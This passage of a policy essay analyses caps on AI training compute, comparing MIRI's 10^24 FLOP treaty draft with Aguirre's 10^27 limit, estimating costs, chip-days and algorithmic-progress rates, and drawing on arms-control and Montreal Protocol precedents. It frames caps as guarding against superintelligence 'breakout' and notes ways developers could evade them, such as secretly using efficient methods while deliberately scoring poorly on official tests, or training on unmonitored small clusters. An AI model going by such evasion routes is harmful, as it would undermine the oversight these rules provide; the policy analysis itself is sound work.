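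The cap blocks the driving model, which would be useful, without improving safety. Training a 20-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens of video would take about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, if the rule of thumb for language models also holds for video. The model might drive better than any person and still be no closer to designing its own successor.

Something similar happened under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, which set a special reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Hooker reports that xTrimoPGLM, a protein model, used about six times that much compute but did not appear much riskier than earlier models. The order would only have required its developers to file a report, but a cap at that level would have stopped them from training it. A biological model that is harmless in the table's sense can still help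 someone design a pathogen, so other laws would have to deal with that risk.

### Exceptions for narrow systems

Article IV of the MIRI draft provides for exceptions that could cover models like the driving system. The coalition's technical body could authorise them for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. It could let a developer exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or presume that certain kinds of run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP should be approved. The United States and China could each veto an exception.

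For ordinary runs in that middle range, the technical body would examine the training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. A carmaker that wanted to exceed the cap would presumably face checks at least as strict. These checks suit narrow models fairly well, because inspectors can see that the data are road video and little else, and a model trained on no text or code is unlikely to learn how to do AI research.

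However, the technical body would not have to grant any exceptions, and the draft contains no test of how narrow a model must be. Under the draft, a carmaker that exceeded the limits without permission would be assumed to be trying to create superintelligence, as would any other developer.

A test based on the share of specialised data would be easy to exploit. Hooker observes that a developer could avoid the executive order's stricter biology threshold by keeping biological data below half of the total. Galactica-120B can work with biological sequences although its developers trained it mainly on other material. If a model qualified for a driving exception when half its data was about driving, a developer could use 51% road video and fill the rest with the text and code that make a model general.

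### Hooker against Heim and Koessler

Hooker objects to the thresholds that governments have already adopted, which mostly trigger reporting and testing requirements. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk changes too quickly for any fixed number to remain a good measure of risk. Better data can replace some compute, and a new architecture can make old comparisons irrelevant. None of the governments that chose 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP explained why. A FLOP count also doesn't reflect what the training was for. If two developers use the same amount of compute, and only one teaches its model to refuse dangerous requests, the law treats the two models as equally risky.

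She adds that a single threshold is unfair to some fields. Every additional language takes up some of a model's capacity, so a developer serving speakers of fifty languages needs more compute than one serving only English speakers to reach the same quality.

Heim and Koessler concede much of this, but reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of thresholds, which is to serve as a first filter. They compare this filter to the EU's rules for online platforms, which require platforms with 45 million monthly users to assess their risks. That number isn't meant to mark the point at which a platform becomes harmful. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise treats compute thresholds as an imprecise way to pre-select models for tests and reports.

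Heim and Koessler also expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, and doubted that post-training would let a model catch up with one that had orders of magnitude more pre-training. GPT-5 is some evidence against that view. Epoch's tenfold saving is within the five- to twentyfold range they cited, but it was enough to change which model was more capable.

Hooker would prefer a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, combined with other measures of risk. This makes sense as a filter, because regulators would always examine the largest models, but a cap set this way would keep tightening even if methods had stopped improving. If the law banned anything larger than 95% of last year's models, every new model would fall below that line, and next year's line would be lower.

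### From a filter to a prohibition

Heim and Koessler's practical arguments also apply to a cap, since officials can still estimate compute before a run starts and a cloud provider can still confirm it. Their argument about proportion is harder to apply. They hold that a cruder proxy for risk should trigger cheaper and "less definitive" requirements, but a ban on training the model is among the most definitive requirements possible.

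Heim and Koessler would accept stronger measures if the threshold were high enough to affect only a few rich companies, which supports Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP more than MIRI's. In 2024 they classed models trained with 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP as already below the frontier, and warned that a threshold in that range was the most likely to catch harmless models.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and warned that regulators would struggle to supervise them all. A filter at that threshold would require paperwork and tests for each model, whereas a permanent cap would stop developers from training any of them.

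Whether that price is worth paying depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be. Suppose a model just above the cap has a probability p of causing a catastrophe that costs H, while a harmless model would be worth B. Suppose also that evaluators catch a fraction q of dangerous models in time. Leaving aside the cost of the tests, a cap is better than a filter when

(1 − q) × p × H > (1 − p) × B

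Suppose p, the chance that a model is dangerous, is one in a thousand, evaluators catch 90% of dangerous models, and a harmless model is worth $1 billion. The cap is then better than relying on evaluators if a catastrophe would cost more than about $10 trillion. Scher and colleagues fear human extinction, which would be a far greater loss. If p is one in a million, the threshold rises to about $10,000 trillion.

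Hooker and Scher and colleagues at MIRI largely agree that nobody knows how likely a model trained with a given amount of compute is to be dangerous. Hooker concludes that governments cannot justify any particular threshold. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but since nobody can reliably predict them before training, they settle for compute as "an available proxy" and set the limit low. Their case for a cap can hold even if compute is an imprecise measure of danger, but it depends on two assumptions, that more precise measures would come too late and that the harm from one missed model would outweigh the benefits of all the harmless models the cap would block.

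A government that accepted that case could still give developers a way to correct mistakes. The EU AI Act allows companies to train models above 10^25 FLOP, so a company can present evidence that its model does not pose systemic risk and avoid the extra duties if the Commission agrees. MIRI's exceptions come before training, so a developer has to persuade officials with its code, data and plans. The licensing in the American bill is much closer to what Heim and Koessler defend, because officials could allow a large general-purpose model and still test it before release.

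## Where to set the first limit

A compute cap needs a specific number, but nobody knows how much training compute would produce a superintelligence. Proposed limits range from 10^24 FLOP in the two treaty drafts to 10^27 FLOP in Aguirre's plan. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked experts how far they agreed with 98 statements, and they disagreed about what role training compute should play and how to set the thresholds.

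### What each number would stop

A limit of 10^24 FLOP would stop the most models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained above it by mid-2025. DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, exceed this limit but would fall well under a limit of 10^25 FLOP.

As of mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it could not rule out. The 33 include GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25) and Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25). Only two have estimates above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, and Epoch marks the Claude estimate as speculative. In September 2026, the largest training run Epoch knew of was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26, so it knew of none above 10^27.

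These estimates are rough. For many closed models, Epoch estimates compute from test scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate of 2.2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 Turbo is therefore compatible with a true figure close to 10^25.

The public record is also out of date. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4 came out in July 2025, one would have passed 10^27 around the end of that year. Aguirre's limit was higher than the training compute of any existing model when he proposed it, as he notes in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, but a model may since have exceeded it.

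### Chips, days and dollars

An H100 chip performs up to 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. In a real training run, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose a developer gets 40% of that speed, or 3.96 × 10^14 operations a second. The length of a run is then

days = training compute ÷ (number of chips × 3.96 × 10^14 × 86,400)

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. A thousand chips perform about 3.4 × 10^22 operations a day and reach 10^24 in 29 days. A hundred thousand chips are a hundred times faster, but 10^27 is a thousand times further, so they need 292 days. That is a little longer than is practical. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are probably uneconomic, since a developer who waited could start later with better chips and methods.

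A developer in a hurry would use more chips. According to Epoch AI, the largest known data centre had the capacity of 1.5 million H100s by November 2026. If its owner could use all of that capacity for one run at 40% of rated speed, the run would reach 10^27 FLOP in under 20 days. It would pass 10^24 FLOP in 28 minutes, which would leave inspectors very little time to notice the run.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, published in November 2025, estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost around $1 million. Scher and colleagues base their cost estimates on October 2025 rental prices for Nvidia's newer B200 chips, running at half their rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic. On H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, the same run takes about 700,000 chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost $1.4 million, which is fairly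 close to MIRI's figure. The table scales MIRI's figure up in proportion to the compute used.

| Limit | Models with estimates above it | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | Chip rental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120B | 29 days | 7 hours | $1 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B | 292 days | 3 days | $10 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | Claude Opus 4, Grok-3, Grok 4 | 8 years | 29 days | $100 million |
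| 10^27 FLOP | None | 80 years | 292 days | $1 billion |

Thousands of companies could afford a million-dollar training run but very few could afford a billion-dollar one, so a lower limit gives inspectors many more places to watch. Under the MIRI draft, anyone may keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring. Using 8-bit arithmetic at half their rated speed, those chips would take two years to perform 10^24 operations. If the limit were 10^27, officials could leave clusters of 16,000 chips unmonitored, and those clusters would also take two years to reach it.

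### MIRI's case for a low limit

Let T be the smallest amount of training compute with which anyone could build a superintelligence, using the methods available when the law takes effect. A limit can prevent superintelligence only if it is below T. Scaling laws can't be used to predict T while methods and data keep changing. MIRI thinks solid predictions might become possible if a halt actually stopped progress in both, but the first limit would already have been set by then.

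What a government can do is ask what each step up would buy and what it would risk. If someone is sure to use the full allowance, raising the limit from L to 10L is worthwhile only if

benefit of the newly legal models > P(L < T ≤ 10L) × H

where P is the probability that T lies in that range and H is the harm a superintelligence would do. Suppose, purely for illustration, that officials think T is equally likely to fall in any of the ten tenfold steps between 10^24 and 10^34. Each step up then adds ten percentage points of risk, and a limit of 10^27 has a 30% chance of permitting a superintelligence. Officials who put only 1% of the probability below 10^27 would see a much better bargain. Neither group could prove the other wrong.

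MIRI compares setting the first limit to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. The comparison works if stopping does far less harm than going over. MIRI believes this is the case, because the world might not get a chance to correct a limit set too high.

MIRI also thinks the cliff may be fairly close. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out their models substantially helping novices develop biological and chemical weapons, and OpenAI was planning a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. MIRI considers the ability to automate AI research especially important because, if many people had it, checking that nobody was doing forbidden research would be harder.

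The last reason is the delay before the limit applies. MIRI imagined its agreement taking effect one to two years after publication, and cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a 10^24 FLOP training run on the agreement's first day would match a run of between 3 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP using the methods of late 2025. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B used roughly that much compute, so much of the apparent gap between those models and the limit would close before the limit took effect. MIRI believes the compute needed has recently been falling even faster.

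MIRI calls its limit of 10^24 FLOP a gamble. It is betting that this is not enough compute to build superintelligence with the methods that exist when the agreement starts. It is also betting that secret research won't make superintelligence possible with 10^22 FLOP, the level below which nobody would monitor training runs.

Where to set the limit depends on its purpose. A government worried mainly about jobs might want a limit so low that no new model outperformed the existing ones, because even modest improvements could put people out of work. MIRI, whose aim is narrower, expects the capability level it wants to prevent to be above that of today's best models. It can't tell how far above, so it recommends staying below them as a precaution.

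The limit can't usefully be lower than what governments can enforce. One reader of MIRI's post on LessWrong objected that the number should depend on this. The reader thought 10^20 FLOP, about 27 hours on a single H100, might be enough for superintelligence. No inspectorate could police computations that small, so a government that shared this view would need a plan other than a cap.

### The case for a higher limit

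Aguirre has a more modest aim for his cap, which is mainly meant to prevent runaway progress to superintelligence. He concedes that it might still allow "some powerful and dangerous systems", and he doubts that any compute limit would prevent dangerous general intelligence unless it were quite low.

He relies on other laws for systems under the cap. Developers of AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable would face strict liability, which means they would pay for harm the AI caused even if nobody could prove they were careless. They could avoid this by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Later, a regulator would license powerful systems on evidence of their safety. A company could therefore train a specialised scientific model with 10^26 FLOP under fairly light rules. Under the MIRI draft, it would need an exception from a body that the United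 States or China could overrule.

A high limit is also less intrusive. Aguirre argues that only a few major companies would have to meet new requirements, and that oversight could rely on usage data from the chips, without access to models or training data. That would make the law easier to pass and leave fewer people with a reason to evade it.

Scher and colleagues reject plans that depend on licensing because nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. They doubt that an official could tell which of two models trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP was safe to allow. If they are right, Aguirre's cap protects the world only if T is above 10^27, and his chapter does not estimate how likely that is. If they are too pessimistic about regulators, their own limit rules out many useful models for little extra safety.

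The arguments for the two numbers in between, 10^25 and 10^26, are mostly practical. Developers who sell in Europe already have to know whether a model has passed 10^25, and a limit there would let companies keep training models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1. A limit of 10^26 would also allow models on the scale of GPT-4.5, whose training compute Epoch estimates at 6.4 × 10^25. Reaching 10^26 in a month would take about 100,000 H100s, and a cluster that large is hard to hide. None of the five proposals uses 10^26.

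### Models trained before the limit

Some existing models will already exceed any limit set below the frontier. Developers have published the parameters of many of these models, and Scher and colleagues don't think anyone could stop people from running their copies. Partly for this reason, the MIRI draft lets people keep using the models that are over the limit. MIRI also believes that existing models don't yet pose the kind of danger the agreement is meant to prevent.

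The draft limits how much anyone can change older models by treating all further training of them as post-training, which it caps at 10^23 FLOP. A thousand H100s would reach that cap in about three days, at a cost of perhaps $100,000. A hospital could adapt an older model to its own records, but a developer could not legally train one with a very large amount of reinforcement learning.

This exemption covers models created before the agreement enters into force, and negotiations could last a year or more. A company that expected to lose the right to train above 10^24 FLOP would therefore have good reason to start its largest run immediately. Negotiators could reduce this incentive by choosing an earlier cut-off, such as the day talks began, but they would then have to decide what to do with models that companies finished in the meantime.

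### Three limits from arms control

Scher and colleagues point out that arms-control treaties often use numerical caps because numbers prevent disputes over what looser words mean. Their first example is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground tests of nuclear weapons above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty hindered the development of larger warheads without abolishing those already in the arsenals, and MIRI's draft would treat large models similarly.

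Under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches of the yield limit a year would not count as violations, because weapons designers could not predict a test's yield exactly. A compute cap has less need of such an allowance, since a developer can count operations during a run and stop at the limit. But the developer can't predict what the model will be able to do, so the cap itself has to be set low enough to leave a safety margin.

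The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have. The United States, Britain and Japan scrapped dozens of large warships, which the treaty listed by name, to meet it. This was harsher than MIRI's draft, which doesn't require anyone to delete a model. The cut-off also led to bargaining over individual ships. Japan insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a battleship it had just finished, and in exchange the Americans completed two more ships and the British built two new ones. A government whose leading company had a huge model nearly ready would probably bargain the same way.

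The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is the closest match, because its negotiators worked backwards from the warning time they wanted. Iran agreed to run no more than about 5,000 centrifuges, keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, and enrich it to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% used in weapons. Under these limits, Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb if it broke the deal, up from two or three months before, and other governments could use that year to respond. Producing the material for a bomb before others can respond is called breakout, and Scher and colleagues use the same word for a similar worry, an attempt to build superintelligence before anyone can stop it.

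The limits in the Iran nuclear deal rested on a calculation that nobody can do for AI. Physicists know how much work it takes to turn low-enriched uranium into material for a bomb, and that amount doesn't change. Iran could develop better centrifuges, which is why the deal restricted those too, but it could not find a way each year to make a given bomb design work with a third of the uranium it needed the year before.

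The compute needed for a given AI capability has been falling about threefold a year. Suppose that building superintelligence requires 10^26 FLOP on the day a limit of 10^24 takes effect. The limit would start with a hundredfold margin, which would disappear in a little over four years if the trend continued. A limit of 10^25 would leave about two years, and a limit of 10^27 would leave none.

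## Lowering the limit as algorithms improve

To hold capability constant, officials have to cut the cap as fast as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, the cap after t years has to be

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

where C₀ is the cap on the first day. With g = 3, a cap of 10^24 FLOP drops to 3.7 × 10^22 after three years.

The time the cap takes to reach some lower level C₁ is

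t = ln(C₀ ÷ C₁) ÷ ln g

To offset algorithmic progress, MIRI's cap would eventually have to fall from 10^24 FLOP to 10^22 FLOP, the level below which nobody monitors training. The cap would reach that level in 4.2 years if the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, in 2.6 years if the factor is 6, and in 1.1 years if it is 60. Researchers have published estimates close to all three factors.

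Errors in estimating g, the yearly rate of algorithmic improvement, compound. If officials lower the cap threefold a year while algorithms improve sixfold, the effective compute available to developers under the cap doubles each year and is eight times higher after three years. If officials lower the cap sixfold a year while algorithms improve threefold, the cap after three years is eight times lower than it needs to be, and it outlaws models weaker than those it allowed at the start.

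### How researchers estimate the rate

The cleanest way to measure g would be to train models with old and new methods at many levels of compute and compare the results. This would be extremely expensive at the scale of modern models, so researchers mostly study models that companies have already released. They need each model's release date, a measure of its capability and an estimate of its training compute, which companies often keep secret.

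The figure of threefold a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues studied models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the same result as a halving time. Across 231 language models, the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3). For image classifiers, the halving time was about nine months.

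The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still takes its figure for algorithmic progress, roughly two- to sixfold a year, from the 2024 study. But the study covers only pre-training, and its data predate the first reasoning models.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to bring the estimate up to date. Any one benchmark is too hard for old models or too easy for new ones, so they combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale covering 179 models. They then assumed that

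capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain in capability from adding compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach the same capability falls by a factor of g = e^(Δb/k).

To estimate k, they needed models that differed in compute but not in method. They used three generations of Meta's Llama, with four models in each, and got an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by about 0.297 a year. This gives

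g = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate of g is very sensitive to k, which is based on only twelve models. The Llama 2 family alone gives a g of about 4, while Llama 3.1 gives about 20. Accounting for all the uncertainty, Ho and colleagues put g between 1 and 50. The cap would never need to fall if g were 1, but would need to fall by 98% a year if g were 50.

### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

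Researchers disagree partly because they are measuring different things. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable models. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to repeat what a developer has already achieved.

Catching up is usually easier than being first, because later developers know the goal is achievable, may have learned how the first developer did it, and can train on text the first model generates.

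MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures catch-up progress directly, using models from 2023 to 2025. For a given score on an index of ten benchmarks, it finds the models that set successive records for reaching that score with the least compute and fits a line through them. The slope of the line is the rate of progress at that level of capability. The median rate across levels is 16-fold a year, and an average weighted toward levels with more data is about 60-fold.

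One pair of models from the Chinese company Alibaba makes such rates easier to believe. A Qwen3 model using about a tenth of the training compute beat a Qwen2.5 model released seven and a half months earlier. If that pace held for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall about 40-fold.

But the individual lines range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The highest figure comes from a score that Grok-3 was the first model to reach and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched about a week later with far less estimated compute. That gap reflects Grok-3's inefficiency rather than a week of algorithmic progress. In the comments on the LessWrong version, a critic argued that such scattered results showed the method was unreliable, and that newer models also score better because developers train them with the benchmarks in mind. The critic still accepted that threefold was too low for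 catch-up. Asked to predict how much less compute developers would need a year later to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a model from September 2025, the critic gave an answer that came to about 13-fold less. The post's overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), a study of 809 models, finds the same difference between frontier and catch-up progress. It attributes 80–90% of the best models' performance to their large training compute. Methods shared across the industry improved only 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024. However, over a little more than two years, the compute needed to reach a modest fixed score on a test of knowledge and reasoning fell 50-fold among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when small developers are included. These drops are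 equivalent to about sixfold and sixtyfold a year.

A developer working under MIRI's cap could learn from the larger, older models that the draft lets people keep using, so the catch-up rate is the better guide to how fast the cap should fall until the developer's own models are about as good. Nobody would have a superintelligence to copy, so the compute needed to build the first one should fall at something closer to the frontier rate. A government that mainly wanted to prevent superintelligence could therefore lower its cap more slowly than one that wanted to keep every new model at the capability level the cap allowed on its first day.

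### Estimates from 2026

In February 2026, Anson Ho revised his view of how fast algorithms improve in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess, including post-training, was tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He also listed a wider interval for the 2024 study, 1.5 to 64, based on updated data.

Ho acknowledged weaknesses in this evidence, including his own. One of his papers assumed that every company's methods were equally good at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could have made the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. Ho still thinks "several times per year" is right, because different approaches give roughly that rate and individual cases support it. For instance, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on a general knowledge test, which implies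 a two- to fivefold improvement per year.

He also doubts that algorithms alone could improve tenfold a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times more efficient than those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two designs are fairly similar. He suspects that most of the gain came from better data, including text written by other models.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised the same month, goes further and argues that core algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. That estimate excludes the gain from adopting the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and choosing its settings well. The author claims no expertise in training such models, but checks the argument against nanochat, a small open-source project that matches GPT-2 for $73. The original cost about $43,000 to train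 seven years earlier. The author splits this 600-fold saving into roughly 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 8-fold from better data, 5-fold from better algorithms and 2.5-fold from tuning the software to the chips.

A compute cap counts operations, so making chips cheaper or keeping them busier doesn't loosen it. Better data does loosen it, because developers need fewer operations for the same result. On the author's figures, the number of operations needed fell about 40-fold over seven years, or 1.7-fold a year. That is much lower than the other estimates, but it is for GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that large developers gain far more from new methods than small developers do.

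In August 2026, *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) still cited a range of 3- to 60-fold a year. Ho's tenfold is a reasonable middle value, but a cap based on it could easily be far too high or too low. If Ho's 80% interval is right, a cap of 10^24 FLOP should fall to between 2.5 × 10^23 and 4 × 10^20 FLOP within two years.

### How low the cap can go

A cap works only on hardware that officials can watch, and the MIRI draft exempts clusters of up to 16 H100s from monitoring. At 40% of their rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s perform about 6.3 × 10^15 operations a second, or 2 × 10^23 in a year.

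If g is 3, the cap reaches that figure in about 18 months. A group with one permitted cluster could then spend a year training a model as capable as the best one the cap allowed on its first day. After that, the group could break the cap without using any hardware that inspectors are supposed to see.

| Estimate | What it measures | g (range) | Cap falls from 10^24 to 10^22 in | Cap falls to 2 × 10^23 in |
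|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 (1.5–64) | 4.2 years | 18 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models | 6 (1–50) | 2.6 years | 11 months |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10 (2–50) | 2 years | 8 months |
| MIRI, median | Catch-up | 16 | 1.7 years | 7 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catch-up | 60 | 1.1 years | 5 months |

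These times could be shorter if the chips use 8-bit arithmetic. At half their rated 8-bit speed, the same chips perform about 5 × 10^23 operations a year, and at g = 3 the cap falls to that level in under eight months. More people will also be able to afford such a cluster. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If that continues, the same capacity will cost about $150,000 after three years.

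Reaching this floor would not immediately be a disaster, because the first models trained outside the agreement's control would be about as capable as those it had already allowed, which MIRI considers acceptable. The danger would come later, when a single unmonitored cluster could train a superintelligence. If that took 10^26 FLOP on the day the agreement took effect, a year-long training run on such a cluster would be enough after about 5.7 years at g = 3, or 2.7 years at g = 10.

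Officials could respond by lowering the size limit for unmonitored clusters. At g = 3, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Scher and colleagues observe that the dangerous machines would eventually include ordinary consumer computers. A gaming computer with a tenth of an H100's speed could perform about 1.2 × 10^21 operations in a year. The cap would fall to that level after about six years at g = 3 and about three at g = 10.

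A government could write a cap of 10^21 FLOP into law but would have no practical way to enforce it, because a training run on a gaming computer doesn't need a data centre, an unusual power supply or a suspicious purchase. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and consider it morally undesirable to try. Barnett concludes that controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. He considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse and, like Scher and colleagues, wants restrictions on research as well as a cap.

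### Sudden jumps

The formula assumes steady progress, but some discoveries equal years of ordinary improvement. The 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the transformer cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2. Scher and colleagues equate this to about two years of average progress.

If someone made a comparable discovery a month after a cap of 10^24 FLOP took effect, a training run at the cap could match one that used 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP with the old methods. That is more than the developers of DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B used. A cap falling threefold a year would take almost 22 months to cancel the gain, even if all other progress stopped.

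Such jumps may not be rare. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes reasoning models, which appeared seven years after the transformer, as an equally large improvement, at least on some benchmarks.

Officials can correct for a jump only once they have noticed it. Ho and colleagues tested how quickly they could detect one with their capability scale, using simulated data in which the pace of progress suddenly doubled. Their method usually detected the change within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average. An official who lowered the cap at every alarm would often lower it when progress had not sped up.

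They also ran the test on real models and found that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.95 from April 2024, just short of the factor of 2 they had chosen as the trigger. An automatic rule with that trigger would not have been set off by what was probably the largest acceleration of recent years. The test also depends on public benchmark results, so it would miss a discovery that a company kept secret.

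A government could instead allow for a sudden algorithmic improvement by starting with a lower cap. To allow for one discovery as valuable as the transformer, it would have to set the cap at 1.4 × 10^23 operations rather than 10^24. Sixteen unmonitored H100s can perform more than that in a year.

### Who may change the number

Governments usually have to ratify changes to a treaty, which can take years. If lowering the cap took two years, algorithms would become 9 times as efficient in the meantime at g = 3, and 100 times as efficient at g = 10.

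The MIRI draft is meant to avoid this delay by letting the director-general of the coalition's technical body change a threshold immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council agreed to it. The council's first members would be the United States and China, and either could block an extension. Scher and colleagues want few countries involved in such decisions so that the agreement can adapt quickly.

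Thirty days is a short time to prove that a jump has happened, since benchmark results might take two or three months to show it. Inspectors could help, because they would see the training code for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and might recognise a new method before its effects showed up in test scores. But if either power refused to extend the change, the old, higher threshold would presumably return, so a veto would favour whichever country expected to gain from more capable models.

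American legislators have been reluctant to give officials even that much freedom. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced as S. 2938, would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a federal testing programme before releasing their systems. It would not cap training, but its legal definition of advanced AI would also have to be kept up to date. The Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight that takes account of improving algorithms, and update it every year. The Secretary could recommend a new definition of an advanced AI system, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and at g = 3 the compute needed for a given capability falls about 2,200-fold in that time. The Sanders–Casar bill is more flexible, since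 the head of its new department would adjust the threshold every year.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is one model for tightening limits quickly without leaving the decision to one official. Its members can strengthen controls on chemicals the treaty already covers by making an "adjustment", which needs no fresh ratification. If they cannot reach consensus, they can adopt it by a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. About six months after formal notice, the adjustment binds every member, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

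Members used this power soon after the treaty began. The original text required developed countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons by the end of the century. In 1990 the members decided to phase these chemicals out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for developed countries forward to 1996.

An AI treaty could copy this division. A vote would be enough to lower the limit on operations, but extending the treaty to something new, such as the compute used to run models, would need ratification. During the six-month wait, algorithms would improve by a factor of 1.7 at g = 3 and 3.2 at g = 10, which is tolerable.

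Lowering a compute cap repeatedly would be politically harder than tightening the Montreal Protocol's limits on chlorofluorocarbons. A kilogram of a given chlorofluorocarbon does the same damage every year, so each adjustment reduced the harm, and industry was developing substitutes. Lowering a compute cap as algorithms improve only keeps the danger where it was, so governments would have to accept new restrictions again and again with no visible improvement. The United States and China are also unlikely to let other countries outvote them on a technology they consider vital to their security.

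### A schedule, an index or discretion

A legislature could avoid these arguments by writing the decline into the law from the start, for example as a threefold cut every January. Companies could then plan ahead, and a deadlock among governments would not loosen the limit. But the schedule would depend on what people believed about g when they passed the law. A law written in 2024 would probably have used the estimate of three, but by early 2026 one of the researchers who made that estimate thought ten was more likely.

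An index would let the cap follow measured progress. A technical body would estimate, perhaps every six months, how much more capable a model trained at the cap had become, and lower the cap to compensate. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the score that the better developers can reach with a given pre-training budget, then checks whether that estimate still holds for later models. This is close to what a regulator needs to know, and it doesn't require estimating k from a handful of Llama models.

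The results also show that the cap would depend heavily on the choice of tests. On four of six benchmarks, estimates from earlier models predicted later models' results with an error below 2%. In mathematics, the best reachable score kept rising. An index based on mathematics would therefore lower the cap steadily, while one based on those four benchmarks might barely move it. Governments would have strong reasons to fight over which tests to include.

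An index would also give developers a reason to hide their progress. A company that published a more efficient method would lower the cap for everyone, including itself. It could avoid this by using the method secretly and deliberately scoring poorly on the official tests. Even if every developer were honest, the measurements would be noisy. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI notes that this would imply progress of 5^12, or 244 million-fold, a year. A usable index would have to average over many models and months, which would make it slow to reflect a real jump in efficiency.

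An official with discretion over the cap can act on evidence that no index includes, such as an inspector's report or an employee's warning, and can ignore an obvious false alarm. But the companies affected would lobby against every reduction, and the easiest decision would usually be to leave the cap unchanged, which would allow more capable models as algorithms improve.

The most important part of the procedure may therefore be the default when the parties can't agree. Under Miotti's draft and probably MIRI's, the cap stays where it is, so deadlock effectively loosens it as algorithms improve. A safer rule would lower the cap automatically at a modest rate, let the director-general cut it faster in an emergency, and require both the United States and China to approve any slowdown, so that either country's veto would protect the reductions.

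## Slowing algorithmic progress under a limit

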